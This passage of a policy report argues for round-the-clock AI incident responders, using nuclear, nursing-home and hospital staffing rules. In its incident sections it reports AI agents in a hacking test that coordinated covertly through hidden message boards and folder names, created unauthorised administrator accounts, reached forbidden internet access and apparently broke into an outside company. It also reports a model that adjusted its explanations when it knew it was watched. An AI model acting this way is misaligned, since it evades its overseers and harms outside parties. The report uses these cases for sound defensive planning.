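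Part 53 replaces the table with a staffing plan. *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations*, in the online federal code (eCFR), sets out the requirements. If a plant needs its operators to control accidents, the plan must include analysis showing that there are enough of them and that they are sufficiently qualified. Every plan must explain how the shift can get engineering help in situations its training and procedures do not cover. The NRC approves the plan as part of the licence, and the eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements* then oblige the company to keep the approved crew.

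In July 2026 the NRC proposed changes to the older routes too. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that applicants could offer alternatives to many fixed criteria without seeking a formal exemption. The agency's chairman, Ho Nieh, called exemptions inefficient and unpredictable. The NRC hopes to have a final rule ready for the commissioners' review around the end of the year.

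### Choosing among the three

| Rule | What it secures | How a company could evade it | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed minimum crew | Qualified people are present | Overwork them, give them no authority, or merge runs to reduce the number of posts | Low: rotas, qualifications and visits |
| Required response time | Somebody decides quickly | Downgrade alerts, or record a stock reason for continuing | Low to moderate: system logs and surprise tests |
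| Approved staffing plan | The crew suits the developer's own work | Choose easy tests, or let the plan go out of date | High: months of expert review |

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) argue in *From Principles to Rules* that, in AI regulation, specific rules are easier to enforce than broad principles but go out of date faster and encourage box-ticking. They recommend starting mostly with principles under close supervision and adding specific rules as knowledge grows. Two of their assumptions fit night cover well: that safety practices are still immature, and that regulators can judge a company's practice better than they can prescribe it.

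The nuclear industry moved in the opposite direction, from a fixed staffing table in 1983 to tailored plans in 2026. By 2026 it had decades of operating experience, accurate simulators and an established method for testing crews. AI developers have none of these for night responders, which makes a tailored plan harder to judge. But they also lack the uniformity that made a fixed table workable for reactors.

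A mixture therefore seems best. The law could require at least one duty responder, on call or at a staffed post, and set a time limit for decisions. Both requirements are easy to check, so the regulator could enforce them from the first day. Only the largest developers would need an approved plan, because a single responder is most likely to be too few for them. Schuett and colleagues accept that some requirements can start out as rules, and the minimum of one responder is a good candidate because having nobody on duty would be hard to defend.

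### Whether automatic shutdown can replace night staff

The strongest objection to the staffing floor comes from the NuScale case. The NRC accepted three operators largely because the reactors need so little operator action. An operator can easily shut down a module and leave it to cool by itself, and in the accidents the plant is designed to withstand, nobody has to do anything for 72 hours. A halted training run is at least as stable, since a model that is not running does nothing. If software can stop dangerous work at 3 a.m. and keep it stopped until 9, a developer may reasonably object to paying for a night responder.

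In Part 53, the NRC accepts that good automation reduces a crew, but not to zero. The rules have a separate class for plants that can control accidents without human action. Even these plants must have enough licensed operators to monitor their reactors continually and take responsibility at all times, and the operators must be able to start a shutdown immediately from wherever they are stationed. Automation may replace a person in some tasks, such as blocking a demand for more power than is safe. But if a plant has to depart from its licence in an emergency, a licensed person must approve the decision first.

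Nuclear reactor regulators may be too cautious, and most alerts at AI developers have lower stakes. The 2026 incidents are better reasons for keeping a person on duty. OpenAI's automatic stop failed on September 20, and somebody had to halt the run by hand. The July break-in at Hugging Face set off no alert, so an automatic stop would not have triggered, but someone reading transcripts might have noticed the attack.

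Stopping a model also doesn't undo what it has done. On July 19 the agents created an administrator account, which would have stayed open after a halt until somebody deleted it. Stolen passwords still work, and an outside company whose servers an agent has entered needs a warning that night. Stopping a model can itself do harm if a hospital or a power company depends on it, and someone has to weigh that harm against the danger of letting the model run.

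Even with automation, a person must judge false alarms and restarts. This is the usual objection to relying on automation, but it is mainly about money. If the work has really stopped, the public is just as safe whether someone restarts it at midnight or at 9 a.m., and the developer bears the cost of waiting. Suppose, again using invented figures, that an idle training run costs $100,000 an hour and a responder costs $500,000 a year. A false alarm at 11 p.m. that nobody reviews until 9 a.m. wastes $1 million, while a staffed post of 5.8 FTE costs $2.9 million a year. Avoiding three such delays a year would cover the cost of the post, so a large developer would probably hire night staff without a law. A small developer whose idle run costs $10,000 an hour would have to avoid 29 such delays, so leaving the run stopped until morning would usually be cheaper.

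A developer might also save money by making the automatic stop less sensitive or letting the software restart the work by itself. Either would remove the safety that justified having no one on duty. A law could therefore exempt training and testing from the staffed post, but not from on-call duty, if the work stops automatically on any urgent alert and stays stopped until a qualified person approves a restart. The developer would have to show through regular surprise tests that the stop works, and get the regulator's consent before changing what triggers it. Models in use by customers would not qualify, because stopping them is not always the safe choice.

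## Training and examining safety staff

Before a law can require a qualified responder, somebody has to decide what that person must be able to do and how to test it. American nuclear plants have had a formal procedure for this since the 1980s. An AI developer could copy most of the steps fairly easily, but it would often struggle to say what the right answers are.

### How nuclear operators qualify

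Congress ordered the NRC to deal with training in the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982, and the agency eventually did so in a binding rule, the NRC's *Training and Qualification of Nuclear Power Plant Personnel*. The rule does not list the education and experience that each job needs. In 1984 the NRC's staff had proposed a "systems approach to training" instead, based on one the Department of Defense used. It starts from what people actually do at work. For a reactor operator, the whole path to a licence and beyond runs roughly as follows:

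1. Trainers analyse the job by watching and interviewing experienced operators.
2. They list the tasks and rate each for difficulty, importance and frequency. A hard, important task that hardly ever comes up needs the most practice.
3. They set a standard for each task, which says what the trainee must do, in what conditions and how well.
4. They train people to that standard in class, on shift beside a licensed operator, and in a simulator that copies the control room.
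5. Candidates sit a written examination with a pass mark of 80 per cent. They also take an operating test, in which an examiner questions them about tasks around the plant and watches them deal with faults in the simulator.
6. The NRC licenses those who pass. A licence lasts six years and is valid only at the plant it names.
7. Operators requalify in a cycle of no more than two years, with an operating test every year and a written examination every cycle.

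The training rule (10 CFR 50.120) also covers staff who don't operate the controls, including shift technical advisors. The NRC requires a new plant to have its training programme running 18 months before it first loads fuel. The company must revise the programme as equipment and industry experience change, and must keep records that inspectors can check, according to FindLaw's *Training and qualification of nuclear power plant personnel*. Part 53 dropped the fixed crew table but kept the systems approach to training, according to the eCFR.

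The evidence that all this improves decisions is thin. The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, describes control room training as particularly intensive and built around simulators, but no one can run a reactor with untrained operators for comparison. Critics of the industry point to individual failures. *The Importance of Nuclear Training*, from the Union of Concerned Scientists, describes a plant where workers misread two monitoring systems and left the nuts on a reactor's lid loose, and the lid lifted during startup. The plant had stopped teaching workers how to check the lid's bolts more than ten years earlier. This is one case, chosen by a critic, and it provides little evidence about simulators.

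The data are better in medicine, where David Cook and colleagues pooled 609 studies of simulation training for health workers in 2011. They found large gains in skill and moderate gains for patients, mostly in comparison with no training. In aviation, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 18 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator in 2013. The pilots handled emergencies well when they were presented as in training, but responded more slowly and less consistently when the same emergencies came as a surprise. A 2018 experiment by Annemarie Landman and colleagues found that pilots who had practised varied, unpredictable faults coped better with a surprise than pilots who had practised predictable ones. A developer that runs the same drill every quarter may therefore leave its staff poorly prepared for emergencies that differ from the drill.

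### The duty responder's tasks

A job analysis for a duty responder would probably find at least the five tasks below. The standards are illustrative.

| Task | Standard | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Read an agent's record of actions | Say within 15 minutes what the agent was trying to do and which systems it touched | A real transcript from the developer's archive |
| Tell a false alarm from a boundary violation | Catch at least 18 of 20 violations, and halt no more than 5 of 20 harmless runs | A mixed set of 40 cases |
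| Stop a run | Halt every copy within five minutes, by hand if the automatic stop fails | An unannounced drill on a working training job |
| Preserve evidence | Copy logs and storage before anyone repairs the system | An investigator tries to reconstruct the run from the copies |
| Notify others | Reach the specialist, the executive and any affected outsider, and separate facts from guesses | A timed call to an examiner who plays the affected company |

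The standard for harmless runs is looser because needless pauses are relatively cheap, but without some limit a candidate could pass by halting everything.

The test needs 20 violations because a weak candidate is more likely to pass a shorter one by luck. If the pass mark is 90 per cent, someone who recognises 70 per cent of violations in the long run has a 15 per cent chance of passing a test with ten violations, but a 3.5 per cent chance with 20. A candidate who recognises 95 per cent would pass either test more than nine times in ten. At 15 minutes a case, the 40 cases take ten hours, so the examination would take two days.

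Stopping a run is easy to learn and rarely necessary, so responders need frequent short drills to keep the skill. Preserving evidence is how OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face break-in, though the task can look like clerical work. According to OpenAI's technical report, its responders found Hugging Face credentials on July 20 among files they had preserved from an outside account the agents had used. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the same credentials after its own investigation. The two companies could then see that they might be looking at the same incident.

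The report's incident response plan consists of triggers for raising an alarm, a procedure for passing it on, a list of the teams involved, and clearer decision rights, but it does not cover training for the people who respond to alarms.

### An exercise based on June 27

The June 27, 2026 alert to on-call staff makes a good exercise because the staff found most of the important facts and still let the test continue. The version below takes its facts from OpenAI's report, but the minutes are invented. The examiner reveals each fact only when the trainee asks a question that would have uncovered it.

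| Minute | What the trainee learns | What a trained responder asks | What the responder does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A security tool has flagged a port sweep (a program trying many network connections to see which ones answer) inside the research network. | Which run is this coming from, and is it still going? | Acknowledges the alert and starts a written log |
| 5 | The traffic comes from agents taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. | Which machines is this test allowed to touch? | Opens the test's written limits, and keeps the alert open |
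| 10 | The agents are using the package service to reach other parts of the network, and are leaving each other messages there. | Did anyone switch on communication between agents for this test? | Learns that nobody did, and halts the run |
| 15 | The run has stopped. | Did the agents change anything that will outlast it? | Has the service's logs and storage copied, then looks for new accounts |
| 20 | Two administrator accounts appeared on the service the previous evening, nine minutes apart. | What have these accounts done, and did the agents reach the internet? | Disables the accounts, and pages the senior specialist and the accountable executive |
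| 30 | In late May another team saw an agent use a similar message board, and saw forbidden internet access. | Has anyone outside the company been affected? | Writes a handover that blocks a restart until someone has explained the behaviour |

The decision comes at minute 10. A trained responder asks what this particular test permits, whereas one who assumes that a hacking test will produce hacking would have closed the alert at minute 5. OpenAI has written that it meant agents to stay isolated from one another in most training and testing, and switched on communication only for some tasks. Unless this run was one of those, the messages broke a limit regardless of what they contained. Under the triggers OpenAI drew up afterwards, unauthorised coordination between agents is itself a reason to raise the alarm.

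It is uncertain whether the real responders could have found the two accounts that night. OpenAI's report does not list them among the findings of June 27, though the team that examined the service on July 5 found an unauthorised account that same day. A halt would have been useful even if the accounts had not been found, because the agents are first confirmed to have run their own code through the service's plug-ins early on June 29, about 29 hours after the end of June 27.

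Trainees should also practice a version of this exercise in which the correct response is to let the run continue and record why. The same alert arrives from the same test, but the port sweep stays within the machines that the agents are supposed to attack, and a researcher has switched on communication. Trainees who practiced only the first version would learn to stop the run whenever they saw a port sweep during ExploitGym. The June 27 case is too well known to use in an examination, so examiners would need less familiar cases.

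### Testing whether a responder understands

A trainee can memorise the right actions without knowing why they are right. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, worry about a similar problem among the executives who approve a model. A company under time pressure, with AI writing many of its documents, can produce a convincing safety argument that no one there understands. The researchers propose that the decision-maker sign a statement saying they understand enough to make the decision, and support this by showing they can explain, reason, predict, challenge and revise.

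An examiner could stop the June 27 exercise at minute 10 and test all five:

- Explain why the agents are leaving messages.
- Work out from the test's limits whether the messages are allowed.
- Predict what the agents will do in the next hour if the run continues.
- Argue against the idea that this is only ExploitGym behaving as it should.
- Say how the discovery of the two accounts changes the assessment.

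The question about prediction may be the most useful, because someone who has only learned to recognise a suspicious log can say little about what will happen next.

The signed statement also records what the decision-maker does not understand and whether that matters. A responder's log could include the same entry. If someone had written there on June 27 "we do not know why the agents are writing to one another," the leaders who restarted testing in July might have seen it.

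Barrett and colleagues tried their method on a fictional robotics company that wanted to use an AI coding agent, and on the argument of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They wrote tests for the five abilities, but nobody has taken them yet. They were also thinking of a deployment decision, which an executive can prepare for. But a responder has 30 minutes, so the examiner would have to test the responder's understanding in advance and rely on it lasting through the night.

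### What is harder than in nuclear power

A reactor operator's licence can last six years because the reactor changes little in that time. AI models change far faster. When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in September, its predecessor was less than a month old, as thezvi pointed out. A two-year requalification cycle would cover many models that behave differently. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, OpenAI found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also began to recognise when it was being watched and to adjust its explanations. A responder who had learned to trust Sol's reasoning would need to learn to trust Astra's less.

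The failures also change. In May and June, OpenAI's agents left each other messages inside files. After staff rebuilt the package service in early July, agents had a new message board within about two days, hidden in folder names. A checklist that told responders to search shared files for notes would have been out of date by then.

The lack of settled knowledge is probably the hardest problem for an examiner. Questions for reactor operators rest on physics and the plant's own manuals, so there is usually a right answer. OpenAI, in a passage that thezvi quotes, says "the emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability" makes it hard to match the rigour of safety arguments in aviation or nuclear power. Two experienced researchers may disagree about whether a quirk in a transcript is harmless. One remedy is to give each case to several experts separately and use it in the examination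 only if nearly all agree. The disputed cases would still be useful for training.

AI developers have plenty of real incidents to learn from, an advantage over nuclear trainers, who must invent most of their accident scenarios. *AI Round-Up* (2026), a summary by the law firm Fladgate, cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which agents exceeded acceptable bounds. The companies can replay the recorded incidents exactly as they happened.

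A certificate could have two parts. The first, which responders would renew every year, would cover stopping runs, preserving evidence, notifying people and applying written limits. The second would be specific to each model. Before a new model's first large run, responders would spend perhaps half a day learning how it differs from the last one, then take a short test on transcripts from the new model. Airlines do something similar when pilots move to a new variant of an aircraft they already fly.

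### Existing courses and certificates

No established qualification covers the whole job. The closest options come from AI safety research and computer security, and they cover different parts of it.

| Task | AI safety research programmes | Government incident courses | Security certificates | AI governance certificates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read an agent's record of actions | Partly | No | Partly | No |
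| Tell a false alarm from a violation | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| Stop a run | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| Preserve evidence | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Notify others | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |

The research programmes include MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced researchers for several months, and ARENA, a course lasting a few weeks where engineers build and test models. Someone who has built an evaluation at ARENA has read many transcripts and knows how a model can cheat. But these programmes prepare people for research and do not drill them in halting a job at night or calling an outside company.

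In the United States, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency has offered free incident response courses with practical exercises. Private bodies such as GIAC examine people in incident handling and forensics, and require them to renew their certificates every four years. A certificate holder knows how to isolate a machine, copy a disk and write an incident report. The entries for these courses are "partly" because the courses train people to catch human intruders, who are unauthorised from the start. An AI agent in a hacking test has permission to attack some things and not others, the distinction that mattered on June 27.

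Governance certificates, such as the AI Governance Professional offered by the privacy association IAPP, cover law and risk management. They would suit an accountable executive better than a responder.

The quickest way to train a competent responder may be to have a security engineer who already holds an incident-handling certificate spend several weeks reading transcripts with researchers. Nobody has published a trial of this, so a regulator should accept anyone who passes the examination, however they trained.

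### Who could set the examination

The state is the obvious candidate to examine safety staff, since it sets the examination for nuclear operators. Australia may take this approach. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) reports that on November 10 the Australian government announced plans for a frontier AI regulator with technical expertise from the country's AI Safety Institute. The government has not yet published a draft law, and the regulator's listed duties do not include training. The American equivalent would be the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which already tests models for the federal government. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that industry insiders doubt CAISI has the expertise or money to examine the most advanced models properly.

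Each company could instead examine its own staff. Under the White House accord, six companies have promised minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027 and an outside auditor by the end of December, according to *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), a report by the Russian state agency Sputnik that quotes the White House. The companies could include training in those standards. But a company that urgently needed night staff would be tempted to pass everyone.

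A professional body, like those that certify doctors, would give responders a qualification they could take to another employer and a code of conduct to cite when a manager pressured them. But members of an existing profession usually found such bodies, and there are hardly any AI duty responders.

The fourth possibility is an industry authority. OpenAI said on September 15 that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies hoped to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) notes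 that the companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. The authority's enforcement powers are still undefined.

*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account by 李, gives the fullest list of the authority's planned work. The authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, explain how companies should keep their voluntary promises, and certify independent auditors. The working group had not decided whether the authority should also test models itself, as CAISI already does. Certifying auditors is similar to certifying duty responders, but the plan does not cover a company's own staff.

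The model for the authority is FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms on the industry's behalf. FINRA examines individuals, and a broker who fails its test cannot sell securities. However, federal law requires most brokerages that deal with the public to join FINRA, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, must approve its rules. The reported plan for AI includes neither mandatory membership nor government approval of rules.

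Without them, the companies could set the standard to favour themselves. They might make it too strict for competitors, for instance by basing the examination on software that only the largest developers own. 李 reports fears that the authority will become a barrier to rivals, especially those that release their models openly. According to Fladgate, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has said that AI companies seeking both new regulation and an exemption from competition law could be "moat digging". For night staff, though, the examination seems more likely to be too easy, because every founding member will have its own rota to fill.

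The companies' best reply is that only they know the work. They have the transcripts and the tools for halting runs, and they employ most of the people who can interpret a strange message between agents. An outsider writing the examination alone would probably ask about ordinary computer security.

The nuclear industry faced the same argument over whether voluntary accreditation was enough. In 1979 the plants' owners set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. An accrediting board first met there in August 1983 and approved five training programmes at the Oconee plant in South Carolina, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). In 1985 the NRC decided to rely on this accreditation and issued only a policy statement instead of a binding rule. The campaign group Public Citizen sued, and in 1990 a federal appeals court held that Congress had called for binding requirements.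 The NRC issued its training rule in 1993, and accreditation continued with the backing of that legal requirement.

A nuclear plant's owner may write the licensing examination, since its staff know the plant best, but the NRC must approve it, and NRC examiners run the operating test. AI developers could likewise supply cases for an examination, while an outside examiner chose among them, added some of its own and decided who passed. An industry authority could be the examiner if a government agency had to approve its standards and could sit in on any test. If the agency lacked experts, it could borrow them from outside evaluators. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft bill from Anthropic that would register such evaluators with the Commerce Department. The agency should assign them itself, because an examiner chosen and paid by the developer would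 have a reason to be lenient.

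## Writing a mandate when qualified people are scarce

An examination can show who is fit to be a duty responder, but it can't increase the number of candidates, and opponents of a mandate say there are too few. Whether they are right depends on the qualifications the law requires. Perhaps several hundred people worldwide are paid to study how advanced AI models go wrong, but the United States alone has more than 180,000 security engineers, who might learn to read a model's transcripts.

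### Counting safety staff

The most detailed public count is *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in September 2025. It estimates that the field has about 600 full-time equivalent staff in technical work and about 500 in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. Over the longer run, technical staff grew by about 21 per cent a year.

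The author found organisations with web searches and an AI research tool, then visited their websites and estimated how many people at each worked on safety. Commenters objected that the count misses people at universities and elsewhere who do safety work under another name. The total also appears to count Apart Research twice, because the list of technical groups has one entry for it with 10 people and another with 40.

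The entries for developers look low, with 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta, or 90 in total. In a separate rough estimate in March, Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, counted about 370 people focused on AI safety, or 3.4 per cent of staff at the companies she covered. Some 200 of them were at OpenAI and two or three at xAI.

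Six months of hiring is unlikely to explain why the count of OpenAI's safety staff rose from 15 to 200. The lower figure probably covers only researchers who study alignment and similar problems, while the higher one may include people who write policy or look for misuse by customers. Neither count was meant to measure how many people could answer an alert at night.

All these counts also go out of date quickly. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 by September 30, 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*, which cites the company's stock market filing. Those totals include everyone from researchers to salespeople.

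Training programmes produce many graduates for the size of the field. According to an unofficial estimate from spring 2026, technical research fellowships will produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates that year, three or four times the number of technical safety staff in the 2025 count. Many of these programmes accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants. MATS, one of the best known, reports that 80 per cent of its pre-2025 participants went on to work in AI safety, but less prestigious programmes probably place a smaller share.

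Organisations still say they cannot find staff, because most of the graduates are junior and there are few experienced researchers to supervise them. Employers therefore look for people who can already work alone. METR had 35 staff in August 2026 and was offering up to $503,000 a year, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider article. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, said it could raise the money to grow many times larger but could not find the people.

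METR's difficulty is good evidence of a shortage of people who can design a new test for a new kind of danger. It is weaker evidence of a shortage of duty responders, who apply written limits and call a specialist when those limits don't settle the matter. A recent fellowship graduate who has read hundreds of transcripts might do that job well. But a responder at three in the morning has no colleagues nearby, and employers say junior people cannot yet work without supervision.

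Security engineers are far more numerous. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 183,000 information security analysts in 2024, with median pay of about $125,000. It has no separate category for reliability engineers, who keep large computer services running and already work on call, so they are included among some 1.7 million software developers. These figures count jobs, so they include many people who have never handled an incident, and employers complain of a shortage here too. But an AI developer could pay twice the typical analyst's salary and still spend only half of what METR offers for its best-paid post.

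### Demand from ten developers

Suppose a law required ten developers to staff three posts each at all hours, two for duty responders and one for a senior specialist. At 5.5 FTE per post, they would need 165 FTE in total, before adding anyone to deal with a heavy load of false alarms.

| Pool | Size | 165 FTE as a share of the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Technical safety staff at four developers, 2025 | 90 | 183% |
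| Safety staff at leading AI companies, March 2026 | About 370 | 45% |
| All technical AI safety staff, 2025 | 620 | 27% |
| All AI safety staff, technical and non-technical, 2025 | About 1,100 | 15% |
| US information security analysts, 2024 | About 183,000 | 0.09% |

If every post required an alignment researcher, the mandate would put more than a quarter of the technical field on shift work. If security analysts could fill every post, developers would need about one analyst in 1,100. Even if only one analyst in a hundred were willing and able to retrain, developers would need 9 per cent of that group.

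A sensible law would draw on both pools. The 20 responder posts would need 110 FTE, mostly engineers. The ten specialist posts would need 55 FTE, all from safety research. The technical safety field is growing by 21 per cent, or about 130 people, a year, so filling the specialist posts would take more than 40 per cent of a year's growth. Most of the newcomers would also be too junior for these posts.

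The loss would be greater in some parts of the field than in others. Someone who studies the mathematics of agents or the inner workings of neural networks may be no better than an engineer at interpreting a strange transcript. People who work on evaluations, monitoring and controlling models that may be untrustworthy do this every day. In the 2025 count, the three largest evaluation groups, the UK's AISI, METR and Apollo Research, had 100 people between them. If developers hired all their specialists from these groups, they would take more than half of the staff, and the outside testing that gives everyone else a view of the developers would suffer most.

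Putting the specialists on call would save almost all of those working hours. Ten rotas of eight people would use only about 3 FTE in total, but they would need 80 qualified people. A developer with only three such people could not run a rota at all, so on-call duty solves the problem of working hours only for large developers.

### The nursing-home rule

The United States recently tried to require round-the-clock cover in an industry that said it could not find the staff. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the main federal health insurance programmes, set minimum staffing for nursing homes in *Minimum Staffing Standards for Long-Term Care Facilities* (2024). Each home had to have a registered nurse on site 24 hours a day, seven days a week. It also had to provide 3.48 hours of nursing care per resident per day, including at least 0.55 hours from registered nurses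 and 2.45 from nurse aides.

Which of the two requirements was stricter depended on a home's size. At 0.55 hours of registered nursing per resident per day, a home with 100 residents needed 55 hours a day, or about seven eight-hour shifts, so one nurse on duty at all times would have provided less than half of that. A home with 20 residents needed only 11 hours under the ratio but 24 under the round-the-clock requirement. The two requirements were equal at about 44 residents (24 ÷ 0.55). Below that size, the round-the-clock requirement was the heavier burden, as it would be for a small AI developer.

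KFF, a health research organisation, found that only 19 per cent of nursing homes already met the new standards, according to McCarter & English's *Federal Rule to Establish Minimum Staffing Requirements for Long Term Care Facilities*. CMS expected staffing to rise in more than 79 per cent of homes but offered no new funding, according to National Law Review's *CMS Finalizes Federal Minimum Staffing Standards for Nursing Homes* (2024). The hourly ratios caused most of this gap, since CMS estimated that most homes already had a registered nurse on site around the clock. CMS estimated that the rule would cost about $43 billion over ten years and require roughly 16,000 more registered nurses and 78,000 more aides.

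To give nursing homes time to comply, the agency planned to phase in the requirements over five years, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *Finalized Nursing Staff Standards Will Impact Most Long-Term Care Facilities*. Urban homes had two years to put a registered nurse on every shift and three to meet the separate ratios for nurses and aides. Rural homes had three years for the first requirement and five for the second.

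A home could also ask for a temporary exemption if the local supply of nurses was at least 20 per cent below the national average, and if it had made a good-faith effort to hire and showed what it was spending on staff. Homes with a record of serious understaffing could not apply. An exemption from the presence requirement covered only eight hours a day, during which a nurse, doctor or other senior clinician still had to be available by telephone. Even in the areas with the fewest nurses, CMS would still have required homes to staff the post for the other 16 hours.

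None of this took effect. On April 7, 2025, a federal court in Texas struck down both the presence requirement and the hourly ratios. A court in Iowa did the same on June 18, in a case that Kansas and other states brought. On July 4, Congress barred CMS from enforcing the standards until September 30, 2034. CMS's *Repeal of Minimum Staffing Standards for Long-Term Care Facilities* (2025) then removed them, effective February 2, 2026. Nursing homes remain under the older minimum of a registered nurse for eight consecutive hours a day and a full-time director of nursing.

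### Law, money and nurses

The courts struck the rule down because CMS had exceeded its authority, not because there were too few nurses. The federal statute on nursing homes requires eight hours of registered nursing a day and otherwise enough nursing to meet residents' needs. CMS had tried to raise the eight hours to 24 under its general powers. According to CMS, the Texas court relied on the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance.

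An American agency would face the same argument if it relied on a general duty to manage risk in existing AI law to require a set number of staff at night, even if there were plenty of responders. New York's new AI office would be especially vulnerable because its statute mainly covers transparency. The legislature should write the requirement for continuous cover into the statute and leave the details to the agency.

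Congress put the delay into a large budget law partly because it needed the savings. The Congressional Budget Office expected the delay to save the federal government about $23 billion over ten years, since public insurance pays for most nursing-home care.

CMS discussed the shortage of nurses mainly in its repeal of the rule. It cited a projected national shortfall of 295,800 nurses and a forecast that by 2037 supply would be 13 per cent short outside metropolitan areas and 5 per cent short within them. Rural and tribal nursing homes had told the agency that they would have to close, even with the exemptions. The National Indian Health Board called the rule catastrophic for efforts to keep facilities open.

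Some of this evidence is poor. According to the repeal, the authorities project "just 63,720 people working as full-time RNs in 2030", but the country already has more than three million registered nurses. The number appears to be an earlier projection of the shortage, copied as though it were the whole workforce. All the evidence is also prediction, because no home ever had to hire a nurse under the rule. Nobody knows how many homes would have failed to find one, or how many of those would have qualified for an exemption.

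The 16,000 extra registered nurses would have been about half of 1 per cent of the profession. The nurses existed, but many worked in hospitals that paid better, and few lived near the smallest rural homes. Pay and location caused the shortage at most homes. The shortage still counts against the rule, because requiring more nurses without funding them does not help a home that cannot raise its prices.

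### California's hospital ratios

A 1999 California law, still in force, required the state's health department to set minimum nurse-to-patient ratios for each type of hospital unit, which gave the department clear authority to choose the numbers. The ratios took effect in January 2004, more than four years after the law passed. An intensive care nurse may have at most two patients. The limit on general medical and surgical wards was six patients per nurse at first and five from 2005. Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger tried to postpone the stricter limit, but a court stopped him.

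California's hospitals did hire more nurses. Linda Aiken and colleagues surveyed 22,336 nurses in California, Pennsylvania and New Jersey in 2006 and found that Californian nurses had on average one patient fewer than nurses in the other two states, and two fewer on medical and surgical wards. Using patient records from 604 hospitals, they estimated that with California's nurse-to-patient ratios, Pennsylvania would have had 10.6 per cent fewer deaths after surgery and New Jersey 13.9 per cent fewer. But they compared the states at one point in time, so other differences between the states' hospitals may explain part of the result.

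Studies that followed hospitals over time are less encouraging. Andrew Cook and colleagues (2012) compared Californian hospitals that the rule forced to hire with those that already complied. Staffing rose at the hospitals that had to hire, but the study found no sign that this reduced bedsores or deaths from treatable complications. Barbara Mark and colleagues (2013) compared California with other states before and after the change. Deaths from complications fell in some groups of hospitals, while certain infections became more common. The mandate clearly increased the number of nurses on the ward, but its effect on patients is still disputed.

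The words "at all times" in the rule caused much of the practical trouble. In a 2009 report by Joanne Spetz and colleagues, hospital managers described having to find a replacement for every meal break. A law on duty responders would raise the same problem, and the figure of 5.5 FTE per post does not allow for breaks.

California's rule had clear legal authority and a long lead time, and it applied to hospitals, which have more money than nursing homes. It also limits patients per nurse, so a hospital that is short of nurses one night can close some beds or send new patients elsewhere. A nursing home can't do this because its residents live there.

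### How AI developers differ

There are about 15,000 nursing homes in the United States and perhaps ten frontier developers. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that Anthropic had revenue of $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and $6.6 million per employee over the previous year. Staffing three posts around the clock takes 16.5 full-time equivalents. Paying them all METR's top salary of $503,000 would cost Anthropic $8.3 million a year, less than two hours' revenue. At $2 million each, they would cost less than seven hours' revenue. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company's stock market debut in November raised another $81 billion.

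A rich developer therefore cannot credibly make the nursing homes' main complaint. Its difficulty is that money does not quickly produce more people who understand frontier models. If ten companies each offer more for the same 600 people, pay rises but the number of qualified people stays the same for a year or two. Employers that cannot match the offers, such as universities, non-profit evaluators and governments, would lose out.

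Unlike nursing homes, developers can draw on the thousands of engineers they employ who already work with the models. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced that it was moving more than 100 employees, including senior technical leaders, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. It had already moved dozens, mostly from the teams that train and run its models. The 100 people are about 2 per cent of its staff and six times the number needed to staff three posts around the clock.

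Anthropic took most of the first group from work that makes models more capable, which weakens the objection that a mandate must take people away from safety research. However, the engineers will not become experts at once, and the company has not said how many of them will answer alerts. Anthropic also did this without a legal deadline. A company that only wanted to satisfy an inspector would find it easier to put its existing safety researchers on the rota. The law could therefore require developers to report where their responders came from.

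Some developers are smaller or have less money. A start-up that trains one model above the legal threshold would be in the same position as the home with 20 residents, because it would have to provide the same continuous cover as a company fifty times its size.

### Remedies

| Remedy | Likely effect | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Making riskier work wait until cover exists | Reduces demand for staff at once and gives developers a reason to hire | Developers describe risky work as routine |
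| Phasing in | Allows time to train people | Models change faster than the deadlines |
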